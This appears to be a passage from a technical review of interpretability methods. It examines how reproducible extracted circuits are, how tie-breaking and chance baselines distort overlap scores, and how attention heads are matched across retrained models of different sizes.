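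Two circuits from the same band differ because of the sample. Two circuits from different bands differ because of the sample and perhaps also because of the band. To compare models whose circuits have different sizes, it helps to subtract the overlap expected by chance:

$$R = \frac{J_{\text{between}} - J_{\text{chance}}}{J_{\text{repeat}} - J_{\text{chance}}}$$

*R* is 1 if circuits from two conditions overlap as much as repeated extractions from one condition, and 0 if they overlap only as much as random circuits.

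| Model | Edges kept | Chance | Same band | Different bands | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.95 |

Overlap between circuits from different bands falls from 0.763 to 0.366 as models get larger, but overlap between repeated extractions from the same band falls at almost the same rate, so *R* barely changes. The fall therefore doesn't by itself show that larger models handle rare and common words with increasingly different circuits. The band does have a small effect on which edges ACDC selects, since the confidence interval for the gap between same-band and different-band overlap excludes zero in all five models. One pair of circuits could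 not have shown this effect, because the gap is only 0.5 to 1.6 times the standard deviation of the overlap across draws. The researchers estimated that detecting it reliably takes two to five draws per band.

Counting the edges that every circuit shares is even more misleading. With three draws pooled, 65.5% of edges appeared in all five conditions in Pythia-70m, but only 15.4% did in Pythia-1.4b. Averaged over separate draws, the share fell from 73.7% to 27.2%. The intersection of several noisy sets shrinks with each set added. If each extraction had an independent 80% chance of picking up a given edge, only about a third of such edges would appear in all five.

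For two checkpoints, *J*<sub>repeat</sub> would come from repeated extractions at both. A circuit that is still forming early in training may be harder to extract consistently than the finished one. If so, a baseline taken only at the end of training would make the early checkpoint look more different than it is.

### Where the variation comes from

An edge's score is usually an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts are sampled. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 variance analysis by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, who found that gradient-based attribution scores vary widely between inputs. Edges with very high scores stay in the circuit when the sample changes, but edges near the cut-off are included for some samples and not others. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the edges found in three same-band extractions appeared in all three.

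Changes in wording have a similar effect, even when they are irrelevant to the task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changed only the names in IOI prompts and extracted circuits from GPT-2 with EAP, the single-gradient method. The circuits for different names differed, and their IoU fell as the circuits included more edges. EAP always gives the same result on the same prompts, so the differences came from the names.

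Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made larger changes to the prompts in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. In one task, entity binding, the prompt lists which item is in which box and the model has to name the item in one of them. They extracted a separate circuit from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each position of the requested item in the list, keeping the top 5% of edges. Circuits for neighbouring positions had a Jaccard similarity of 0.60 to 0.76, but those for the first and eighth positions had only 0.41. If one checkpoint's prompts mostly asked about early items and another's mostly about late ones, this difference could look like an effect of training.

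The search order also affects the circuit. Within a layer, ACDC normally goes through the heads by index. Chen and colleagues shuffled this order and kept the threshold fixed. Their IOI circuits averaged about 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every circuit, while 608 appeared in at least one. This complicates comparisons between seeds, because two models that differ only in the order of their heads could yield different circuits, even if the researcher had matched the heads perfectly.

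The type of ablation affected the size and stability of these circuits. When ACDC replaced the removed edges' values with zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts, the average circuit grew from 353 to 2,195 edges. Of the 6,951 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 302 appeared in all of them.

For methods that learn which edges to keep, how much two circuits differ depends on the training objective. Edge Pruning, for example, tunes a mask over all edges by gradient descent. On IOI, the least similar pair of circuits from different random seeds had an IoU of 0.34 when the mask was trained to reproduce the model's full output distribution, but 0.064 when it was trained only to get the answer right. There are probably more ways to choose the right name than to reproduce the probability of every word in the vocabulary.

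The choice of threshold affects the overlap between two circuits mostly by changing their sizes. On the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that moving the ACDC threshold one step up or down changed a circuit's size by a factor of two to three. If one circuit is twice the size of another, their IoU can't exceed 0.5, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) addresses this by pruning one graph of scored edges under many settings and recording how often each edge survives. The edges that survive every time form the consensus circuit. This shows which edges depend on the threshold, but every pruning starts from the same scores, so the consensus may still depend on the prompts.

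### Tied scores in a comparison of two checkpoints

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, obtained both high and near-zero head overlap from the same extracted circuits. Their transformer learned to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. It reads a list of hypotheses and a goal, and predicts the next tactic, the command that advances the proof. The four simplest tasks each need one rule. For example, given proofs of *p* and *q*, the model proves "*p* and *q*" by joining them. Five other tasks combine rules. To prove "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" without a proof of *r*, the model has to choose the left side and then join two proofs. The names and irrelevant hypotheses change at random but the rules stay the same, so the researchers know which steps each task requires.

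The main comparison is between two checkpoints of an eight-layer architecture with 128 heads per layer. One is an ordinary dense model. The other is 75% weight-sparse, meaning that training held three-quarters of its weights at zero. Both went through supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. Sheng and Fu extract three objects that could each pass for "the circuit":

- The core circuit is a compact set of MLP neurons and attention-output channels that preserves the predicted tactic when the other candidates are ablated.
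- The extended support graph comes from the same kind of search, but also includes the parts that read from the residual stream, set attention and write results back.
- The fixed-loss pruning graph comes from a ranking of components. It is the smallest set of top-ranked components, among the sizes tested, that keeps the model's loss within a budget.

To compare heads, the researchers took the ten heads in each model with the most selected connections passing through them. The dense and sparse models' top tens had a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.666 on prompts that both models solved and 0.554 on near misses. But many heads had equal counts, and the program broke ties by head index. Breaking ties at random, with the circuits and counts unchanged, reduced the similarity to 0.028 and 0.027.

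Suppose the same 200 heads tie for the highest count in both models. A program that selects ten heads and breaks ties by index will select the same ten for each model, giving a Jaccard similarity of 1. If it instead chose ten of the 200 at random for each model, the similarity would average about 0.03.

Sheng and Fu's significance test did not reveal the problem. They compared the original overlaps with those from random draws among the heads that had appeared in any top ten. The random overlaps averaged 0.199 and 0.185, and the observed ones were far higher (*p* < 0.001 for both). The test correctly ruled out random selection, but index order is not random, even though it is unrelated to what the heads do.

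Head indices may also not correspond between these two models at all. Both checkpoints are labeled "training seed 123", but the paper does not state that they began from the same weights. Even if they did, the models trained separately, one of them under a severe constraint, so their heads could have taken on different roles. Sheng and Fu's other comparisons give further reason to distrust the index-based scores. Between models with *different* training seeds, index-order selection gave average head overlaps of 0.53 to 0.95. Head indices don't correspond between seeds, so most of that overlap most likely comes from the tie rule.

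Ranking heads by their measured effects gave almost no overlap between the dense and sparse models. Sheng and Fu used a second pair of checkpoints, from training seed 42, and ablated each of the 1,024 heads separately on all nine tasks. The two models' top ten heads had a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.00585, which is what one shared head in one of the nine tasks would produce. Random sets would average 0.00534. The low overlap doesn't show that the models use different mechanisms, because reordering one model's heads could give the same result.

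Sheng and Fu's other measure groups connections into "edge bundles" by layer, by the type of component at each end, and by how those components relate to the single-rule circuits. The bundles don't use head indices, so reordering heads within a layer leaves them unchanged. The top ten bundles had an overlap of 0.163 on solved prompts and 0.142 on near misses.

| Score for the top ten bundles | Solved prompts | Near misses |
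|---|---|---|
| Observed overlap | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Random draws, all bundles equally likely | 0.126 (*p* = 0.04) | 0.117 (*p* = 0.10) |
| Random draws, weighted by each model's scores | 0.155 (*p* = 0.32) | 0.137 (*p* = 0.39) |

Whether the first of these overlaps is significant depends on the baseline. The weighted baseline is harder to exceed, because when the same few bundles are common in both models, they will often match by chance. At other sparsity levels, the overlap did exceed the weighted baseline. With half of the weights at zero, for example, the overlap was 0.326 and the baseline was 0.186.

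Repeated extraction from one checkpoint gave a bundle overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, compared with 0.163 between the dense and sparse circuits. This gap is weaker evidence than it appears that the two circuits differ by more than extraction noise. For the sparse checkpoint, random draws already scored 0.75 to 0.77, probably because there were often barely more than ten bundles to choose from. The dense checkpoint's repeats beat their baseline of about 0.6 by a clearer margin of 0.17 to 0.18. Sheng and Fu also ran the repeats on the seed-42 checkpoints, with a different implementation of the extraction, so the two sets of numbers can't be used together directly in the formula for *R*. The full rankings were more informative than the top tens. On a score that gives most weight to the top of the list, agreement between repeats was 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.4 for shuffled rankings.

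Circuit size was easier to reproduce. Sheng and Fu compared models that had started reinforcement learning from three different supervised checkpoints. When they repeated the core extraction, the average fraction of selected components changed by at most 0.01, and the three groups kept the same order by size. However, two circuits of equal size can have no components in common. The order by size also depended on the loss budget in the pruning graph, where raising the budget from 0.04 to 0.08 changed which group had the largest circuits.

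### How different two faithful circuits can be

Chen and colleagues looked for the largest possible difference between two good circuits, which random variation between extractions doesn't show. They used DiscoGP, which learns an edge mask and sets every unselected edge to zero. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

On IOI in GPT-2, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name on every test prompt, but they shared only 96 edges (an IoU of 4.1%). Random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46 edges (an IoU of 1.9%). Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance, but it is about twice the chance level, even though the search was meant to avoid overlap.

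The node IoU for the same pair was 64.2%. The two circuits apparently include 67.7% and 73.0% of all nodes, and random sets that large would have an IoU of about 54%, so most of the node overlap comes from the circuits' size. Someone could report that the circuits were largely the same after comparing only nodes, or almost unrelated after comparing only edges.

For comparing checkpoints, the overlap without the penalty is more useful than the 4.1%, which shows how much freedom the method leaves rather than how much its results ordinarily vary. Two ordinary runs with different random seeds had an edge IoU of 18.5% on IOI and between 19.7% and 26.4% on the other eight tasks. An IoU of 20% between two checkpoints would therefore be similar to the overlap between two runs on one checkpoint.

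Over 20 runs without the penalty, only 20 edges appeared in every IOI circuit, 0.3% of all the edges that appeared in any. Each run selected about 3% of edges, so chance would almost never put even one edge in all 20 circuits, though Chen and colleagues treat such an intersection as negligible. Even when the penalty pushed the search away from this small core, 11 edges still appeared in every circuit. By intersecting circuits in this way, the researchers obtained an 11-edge circuit that got more than 90% of prompts right by itself.

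They then reduced the core to three edges, which run from the input through the first MLP block to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output. This chain scored 86.7%. Wang and colleagues had classed 10.7 as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the logits of the names it attends to. Without any query or key input, the head presumably spreads its attention evenly, so it would lower "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary", which occurs once. If that is how the chain works, it gets the right answer without the S-inhibition heads and name movers that matter in the full model. When a circuit does well with everything else set to zero, its parts may be working in a way they don't normally work in the full model.

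Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike the backup name movers, which take over only after an ablation. One of their results is hard to reconcile with this. When they removed only the first circuit's edges, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Either accuracy depends heavily on the 96 edges the two circuits share, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

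### Many mechanisms, or many descriptions of one

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that one task can have many separate mechanisms, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that different circuits can be partial descriptions of the same mechanism. Overlap scores alone are consistent with either conclusion, so choosing between them requires running the circuits.

Bayat Makou and colleagues first tested whether each circuit worked on a different sample from its own band. Averaged over each model's circuits, accuracy on the different sample was 99% to 102% of accuracy on the circuit's own sample, even where three extractions shared as few as 21% of their edges. They then tested whether edges found for only one band, such as rare words, helped mainly with that band when added to the edges common to all conditions. The average gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the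 edges' own band. The small advantage for the edges' own band was no longer significant when the researchers ablated with average activations, and it nearly disappeared when they ablated with zeros.

The edges common to all five conditions were not enough to match the full circuit's accuracy, especially in Pythia-1.4b, where they recovered only 14% of it. But edges selected in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in the four larger models. Each extraction seems to find most of a common set of edges but miss different parts of it, so keeping only the edges found every time discards much of what the model uses.

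In another test, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted value at least 94% of the time. They also trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. The transfer tests detected the difference in the six models where direct ablation had confirmed that the two behaviors used different components, so the tests can find separate mechanisms when they exist.

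Still, successful transfer is better evidence that the circuits aren't specialized than that they share a single mechanism. Two different copying procedures could each work for both rare and common words, and circuits built from them would pass every transfer test. The replacement experiment provides stronger evidence because it shows that later layers can use the intermediate results interchangeably, but it doesn't show whether the model computed those results in the same way.

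Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task in three models and found many circuits that did not transfer. They counted a transfer as failed only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded the noise they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

| Outcome | Pairs | Median edge Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one of the circuits works on the other variant | 86 | 0.55 |
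| Neither circuit works on the other variant | 7 | 0.45 |

In the entity-binding task, the circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item. One-way transfer could mean that one mechanism contains the other, but the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are good evidence that a single task can involve different mechanisms. Edge overlap could not distinguish the first two outcomes.

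Extraction can also merge separate mechanisms into one circuit. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers and extracted one circuit from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, although the circuits extracted for each task separately did badly on the other task's prompts. Almost all of the merged circuit's edges were in one or both of the single-task circuits. If a dataset covers two mechanisms, the extracted circuit could change during training simply because the model's relative reliance on them shifted.

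Sheng and Fu also found a structural difference that affected accuracy. In a sparse model after reinforcement learning, they ablated the parts of each combined task's core circuit that were not in the circuits for the single rules. Accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. In the three other checkpoints they tested, the same ablation sharply reduced accuracy on some combined tasks and had little or no effect on others.

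These results are consistent once they are separated by what changed between searches. When only the sample or the random seed changes, circuits can differ in most of their edges and still be interchangeable, so they are better read as several descriptions of one mechanism. Chen and colleagues' penalized circuits are harder to interpret this way, because the search was designed to find alternatives. When the structure of the prompts changes, a circuit found on one structure often fails on another, which is better evidence that the mechanisms differ. Low overlap between two checkpoints' circuits should count as a change in mechanism only if it is below the repeat baseline and the transfer tests also fail.

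### What a comparison should report

Sheng and Fu recommend that studies state which kind of graph they extracted, the extraction rule and its threshold, the scoring and tie-breaking rules, and the random baseline. Studies should also say whether query and key inputs count as separate nodes, and whether the conclusion concerns heads, edges or some coarser grouping. Checking the tie-breaking rule is very easy. If breaking ties at random changes the overlap much, the score mostly reflects the order in which the program lists the heads.

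It is important to say whether the ablation in a transfer test spares only the selected edges or every edge that leaves a selected component. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five conditions and tested both ablations. Depending on the model, average accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 when only those edges were intact, and from 0.51 to 0.99 when every outgoing edge of the same components was intact. Two circuits with different edges may both pass the second, more lenient test because of connections that neither circuit contains.

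Repeated extraction takes the most compute. The copying study used about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten for each of its 75 circuits, and three extractions at each of 50 checkpoints would produce 150 circuits, twice as many. Repeating the extraction at only a few checkpoints, early, in the middle and late in training, would take less compute, and those repeats could serve as the baseline for the other checkpoints. Repeats also give a better circuit. In the copying study, keeping the edges that most draws selected raised accuracy by about five percentage points over a single extraction.

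## Matching attention heads by their attention patterns

When two models are trained from different seeds, a head's index in one doesn't identify its counterpart in the other, so heads have to be compared by what they do. Their attention patterns are the easiest behaviour to compare. On a prompt of *n* tokens, a head's pattern is an *n* × *n* matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the weight that position *i* gives to token *j*. Each row sums to 1, and entries above the diagonal are zero because a position can't attend to later tokens. Because the rows and columns stand for tokens, not directions in activation space, a model 512 dimensions wide and one 4,096 wide produce matrices of the same shape, with corresponding entries in the same places.

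The models have to split text in the same way. If one tokenizer splits a sentence into 12 tokens and another splits it into 14, the entries of the two attention patterns don't line up.

### From one prompt to a stability score

Bali and colleagues used attention patterns to test whether a model retrained from a new seed develops the same heads again. They chose one model as the anchor and scored each of its heads in four steps:

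1. Run a prompt through the anchor and one retrained model. Flatten the anchor head's pattern and a candidate head's pattern into two long vectors, and take the cosine of the angle between them.
2. Average this cosine over 100 prompts.
3. Do the same for every head in the same layer of the retrained model, and keep the highest average. This is the best match.
4. Repeat with every other retrained model and average the results.

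For head *i* of anchor *m*, with *N* models and a prompt set *P*, the stability score is

$$S_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\!\big(A_i^{m}(p),\,A_j^{n}(p)\big)$$

where *j* runs over the heads in the same layer of model *n*. Reordering the heads in a layer doesn't change the maximum, so the score copes with permutation symmetry.

A score of 1 means that every retrained model has a head with an identical pattern. Unrelated heads score above 0, because attention weights are never negative and the first token can only attend to itself. For example, the patterns of a head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the first token agree only in the first two rows. Their cosine is 2/*n*, or 0.40 on a five-token prompt and 0.04 on a fifty-token prompt. A head that spreads its attention evenly has a cosine of 0.68 with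 either head at five tokens and 0.30 at fifty.

The study covered 26 architectures, counting each choice of optimizer separately. Twenty-four were small models with two, four or eight layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks, trained with one of two optimizers. The other two were GPT-2 small trained with each optimizer. Bali and colleagues trained every small architecture from 50 seeds and GPT-2 small from five. ChatGPT wrote the 100 prompts, which are unfinished openings of texts such as stories, emails, recipes and code.

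### Which heads come back after retraining

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the output. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. When the researchers allowed a match in any layer, scores rose slightly, but the dip in the middle layers remained.

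The optimizer also made a difference. AdamW is a version of the standard Adam optimizer that shrinks the weights a little at every step. It clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP blocks, while leaving perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) almost unchanged. Bali and colleagues tried it because layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads. Across the 18 architectures with more than two layers, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.96 to −0.03. (With only two layers, a correlation is always exactly 1 or −1.)

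AdamW may raise the score partly by flattening the attention patterns, since smaller query weights tend to make attention more diffuse. Two diffuse patterns look alike whatever the heads do, while two sharp patterns that pick out different tokens have a cosine near zero. Scoring randomly paired heads under both optimizers would test this explanation, because flattening would raise their similarity too.

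Prompt length raises a similar problem. The researchers cut 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 words and found that stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens in longer text. An exact counterpart would score 1 at any length, so the fall shows that many matches are imperfect. But part of the fall comes from the similarity measure itself. Unrelated heads also score lower on longer prompts, as in the drop from 0.40 to 0.04 above, so scores from prompts of different lengths aren't comparable.

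To see whether unstable heads matter, Bali and colleagues set each head's output to zero in turn and recorded the change in perplexity. Within each layer, they correlated this change with the heads' stability. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to become more negative with depth, and the researchers conclude that unstable heads matter more in later layers. In a layer of eight heads, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so the evidence is the trend across layers rather than the result in any single layer. If the trend is real, comparing only the well-matched heads will leave out some of the heads the model most depends on.

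### The residual stream and centered kernel alignment

Retrained models make similar predictions even though the heads in their middle layers differ, so Bali and colleagues suspected that the residual stream is more stable than the heads are. Its coordinates don't correspond between seeds, so they couldn't compare it entry by entry. Instead they used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced for comparing networks.

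CKA gets around the coordinates in much the same way as attention patterns do, by using a matrix indexed by something that both models share. For each model, it takes the inner product of the activations for every pair of prompts, which gives a prompt-by-prompt table of similarities. It then measures how well the two tables agree. If *X* and *Y* hold the two models' activations, with one row per prompt and each column centred on zero, the linear version is

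$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating either model's activations, or multiplying them all by one number, leaves it unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately did not make it ignore every invertible linear transformation. They proved that an index which does so gives the same answer for any two full-rank sets of activations with at least as many dimensions as examples. With 100 prompts and 512 dimensions, such an index would be useless.

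The residual stream scored as consistently more stable than the heads. But its stability was measured with CKA and the heads' with cosine similarity between attention patterns, and the two measures have different chance levels.

With few prompts, the chance level of CKA can be very high. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. When both models have *d* dimensions and there are *n* examples, it simplifies to *d*/(*d* + *n* + 1). Two unrelated sets of random activations with 512 dimensions would score about 0.84 on 100 prompts and 0.05 on 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers the figure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, derive the exact average over random pairings of the examples:

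$$\text{chance CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{r_X\,r_Y}}{n-1}$$

Here *r* is a model's effective number of dimensions, which is high when the variation is spread over many directions. If *r* is 20 for both models, the chance level on 100 prompts is 0.20.

Bali and colleagues used a version of CKA with a radial basis function kernel, which scores two prompts by how close their activations are. The figure of 0.84 doesn't apply exactly to this version, but the same problem arises. If the prompts' activations all lie about equally far apart, as random vectors in many dimensions do, the centred tables are nearly the same for any two models and CKA is close to 1. The number of prompts is also small for a stable estimate. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA needed about 10,000 images to give stable values when comparing vision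 models.

Other weaknesses can make CKA too low. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that linear CKA between two identical sets of activations falls sharply if a single example in one set is moved far enough away. The move need not affect the network's output, because the next layer may be insensitive to the direction in which the example moved. They also trained networks to have a high or low CKA with little change in behaviour. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations can also lower CKA, and according to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), so can rescaling or duplicating some features.

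The high chance level is easy to correct for. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffle one model's examples so that they no longer line up with the other's, and recompute the score many times. They take a high quantile *c* of these scores as the new zero and rescale the observed score *s* to (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). If *c* were 0.84, a CKA of 0.95 would become 0.69. Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version of CKA, which averages zero for unrelated data. Either correction would help show how much of the residual stream's apparent stability comes from the small number of prompts.

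### Best match and one-to-one assignment

The maximum in step 3 allows several heads to claim the same partner. Suppose a layer has three heads, with these similarities between the anchor's heads and those of a retrained model:

| | Head B1 | Head B2 | Head B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Head A2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Head A3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

All three anchor heads match B1 best, with an average score of 0.80. One-to-one assignment instead gives each head a different partner and maximizes the total score. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for an average of 0.67. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every ordering, so it is practical even for a layer with dozens of heads.

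The best-match score also depends on which model is the anchor. Starting from the B heads, the highest values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.67. Each of the anchor's heads has a fairly good counterpart in the retrained model, but two of the retrained model's heads have only mediocre counterparts in the anchor. Bali and colleagues write that best match removes the need for Hungarian matching. It does handle differences in head order, but the score doesn't show when three heads in one model correspond to a single head in another.

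One-to-one assignment has the opposite fault. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared both methods on the units of image-recognition networks trained from different seeds. It gives the example of one network that uses six units to represent faces and another that uses five. One-to-one assignment leaves the sixth unit to pair with something almost unrelated, even though both networks represent faces well. Best match never gives a lower average than one-to-one assignment, and for most units in the first layer the two methods chose the same partner. A large gap between the two averages therefore suggests that the models divide functions differently among their components. Li and colleagues also found that units in the first and last convolutional layers matched better than those in between, similar to the dip in transformers.

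The maximum similarity also grows with the number of candidate heads. If similarities between unrelated heads were normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 8 would average about 0.64 and the best of 16 about 0.68. Bali and colleagues found a somewhat smaller gap between the most and least stable layers in their 16-head models than in comparable 8-head ones. Having more candidates might partly explain the smaller gap.

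Choosing a head's partner and scoring the match on the same prompts also biases the score upward, though averaging over 100 prompts should keep this bias small. The best-match score defined in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) avoids the bias by choosing partners on one set of inputs and measuring their similarity on another.

### Easy matches in early and late layers

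If all the heads in a layer have nearly the same attention pattern, each will closely match a head in any model whose heads also have that pattern. Bali and colleagues measured how much each head resembles the others in its layer. Heads were most alike in early and late layers and most distinctive in the middle, so the curve of similarity across layers has the same shape as the stability curve. The researchers present this distinctiveness as a second property of the middle layers, but it could also be the reason their heads are less stable.

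Take two invented heads. An early head has a best match of 0.96 in the retrained model, but its most similar neighbour in its own layer already scores 0.95. A middle head has a best match of only 0.70, and its most similar neighbour scores 0.40. Using the neighbour's similarity as the zero point gives

$$\frac{0.96-0.95}{1-0.95} = 0.20 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.70-0.40}{1-0.40} = 0.50$$

The early head is more stable by the raw score, but the middle head is more stable by the adjusted score because its match distinguishes it from its neighbours, whereas the early head's match barely does.

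A high best-match score doesn't show that two heads are the same, because different heads within a single model can also match closely. *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) matched each head in a 24-layer BERT language model with its closest counterpart in the previous layer and found surprisingly high similarity for most heads. *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same for adjacent layers of large language models. In that study, pairing heads by index gave no higher similarity than pairing them at random, but pairing each head with its most similar counterpart did.

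Inactive heads, which often attend to the marker at the start of the text, probably add to the problem. Bali and colleagues' published configuration adds this marker by default. An induction head is mostly inactive on a prompt without repetition, so it could match almost any other inactive head there. This is a good reason to use prompts from the task whose circuit is under study.

The cross-layer results partly answer this objection. The best matches for early heads were more concentrated in a single layer than those for middle heads, whereas they should have been scattered over many layers if early heads were interchangeable. So the patterns identify the layer, but it remains unclear whether they identify a particular head within an early or late layer.

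### What a pattern leaves out

An attention pattern shows where a head reads from but not what it writes. In the IOI circuit, name movers and negative name movers both attend to names but have opposite effects on the logits, so comparing patterns could give a high match score to a name mover in one model and a negative name mover in another.

The weights can mislead even about how much each token contributes, because the head multiplies each weight by a value vector and these vectors vary in length. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes replacing each weight with the length of the weighted vector that the head adds. The result is still a token-by-token matrix, so the four steps above would work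 on it unchanged. This would distinguish a head that writes a lot from one that writes almost nothing, but it wouldn't separate the two kinds of name mover, which differ in the direction of what they write.

### Pairing layers in models of different sizes

Step 3 looks for a match in the same layer, which makes sense only if both models have the same number of layers. For models of different depths, researchers usually match layers by relative depth, so layer ℓ of a model with *L* layers corresponds to layer ℓ*L*′/*L* of a model with *L*′ layers.

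The best evidence for this comes from activations. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 open language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each of 2,048 web texts, they found the ten other texts with the most similar activations at a given layer, then counted how many of those were also in the top ten at a layer of another model. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.5%. For every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths agreed more than other layers did. Middle layers agreed about as well as early and late ones, which is some independent evidence that the dip is in the heads and not in the residual stream.

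The correspondence with relative depth is loose, however. In one of their examples, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) shared seven of ten neighbours for a particular text, whereas relative depth would have paired layer 10 with layer 13. The departures are also systematic when the models differ greatly in size. Between Mistral-7B, with 32 layers, and Llama-3.1-70B, with 80, the early layers corresponded almost one-to-one, and the larger model's middle layers corresponded to far fewer layers in the smaller one. Relative depth would pair layer 10 of Mistral-7B with layer 25 of the Llama model, but the one-to-one pattern suggests a match near layer 10.

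The rule is probably safer within a family of models. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) examined how well linguistic properties such as syntax explain the activations in each layer of 43 models. The layer they explained best was at a similar relative depth across sizes within each family, but at different relative depths in different families. *Towards Universality* (2024), however, found that relative depth worked across architectures, between a 12-layer Pythia model and a 24-layer Mamba model, which doesn't use attention. For heads, Bali and colleagues offer only visual evidence. On a two-dimensional map of heads from all their architectures, based on the heads' outputs, heads at similar relative depths cluster together. Attention patterns can mostly be compared only within a family anyway, because different families usually have different tokenizers.

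Searching several layers for the best match avoids having to fix a rule for pairing layers, but the extra candidates raise the chance level, especially in deeper models. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the whole search on each shuffled copy of the data. After this correction, most of the apparent increase in CKA similarity between language and vision models with language model size disappeared. Shi and colleagues dispute the conclusion, showing that the correction can itself reverse a trend when the chance level grows faster than the score. This happened for the LLaMA-1 models, where a size trend of 0.68 became −0.85. When they fixed the comparison at the middle or last layer, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign. For heads, too, it seems better to choose the layer pairing before looking at the scores, then check whether moving it by a layer or two changes the result.

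## Matching attention heads by functional role

Researchers can match heads across models by testing every head for a known function and labeling it with the result. Head 5 in layer 2 might be labeled an induction head, for example, and heads with the same label count as counterparts. Each model is tested separately, so the models can differ in width, depth and even tokenizer. Comparing attention patterns works only if both models split text in the same way, and even a close match doesn't show what the two heads do.

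Each test gives a head a role score based on attention patterns, weights or ablation. A head can score high on one kind of test and low on another.

### Scores from attention patterns

The simplest is the previous-token score. For a text of *n* tokens, it is the average weight that head *h* gives to the token just before the current one:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

Here *A<sub>h</sub>*(*i*, *j*) is the attention from token *i* to token *j*, and the sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. A head with a score of 0.8 puts, on average, 80% of its attention on the previous token.

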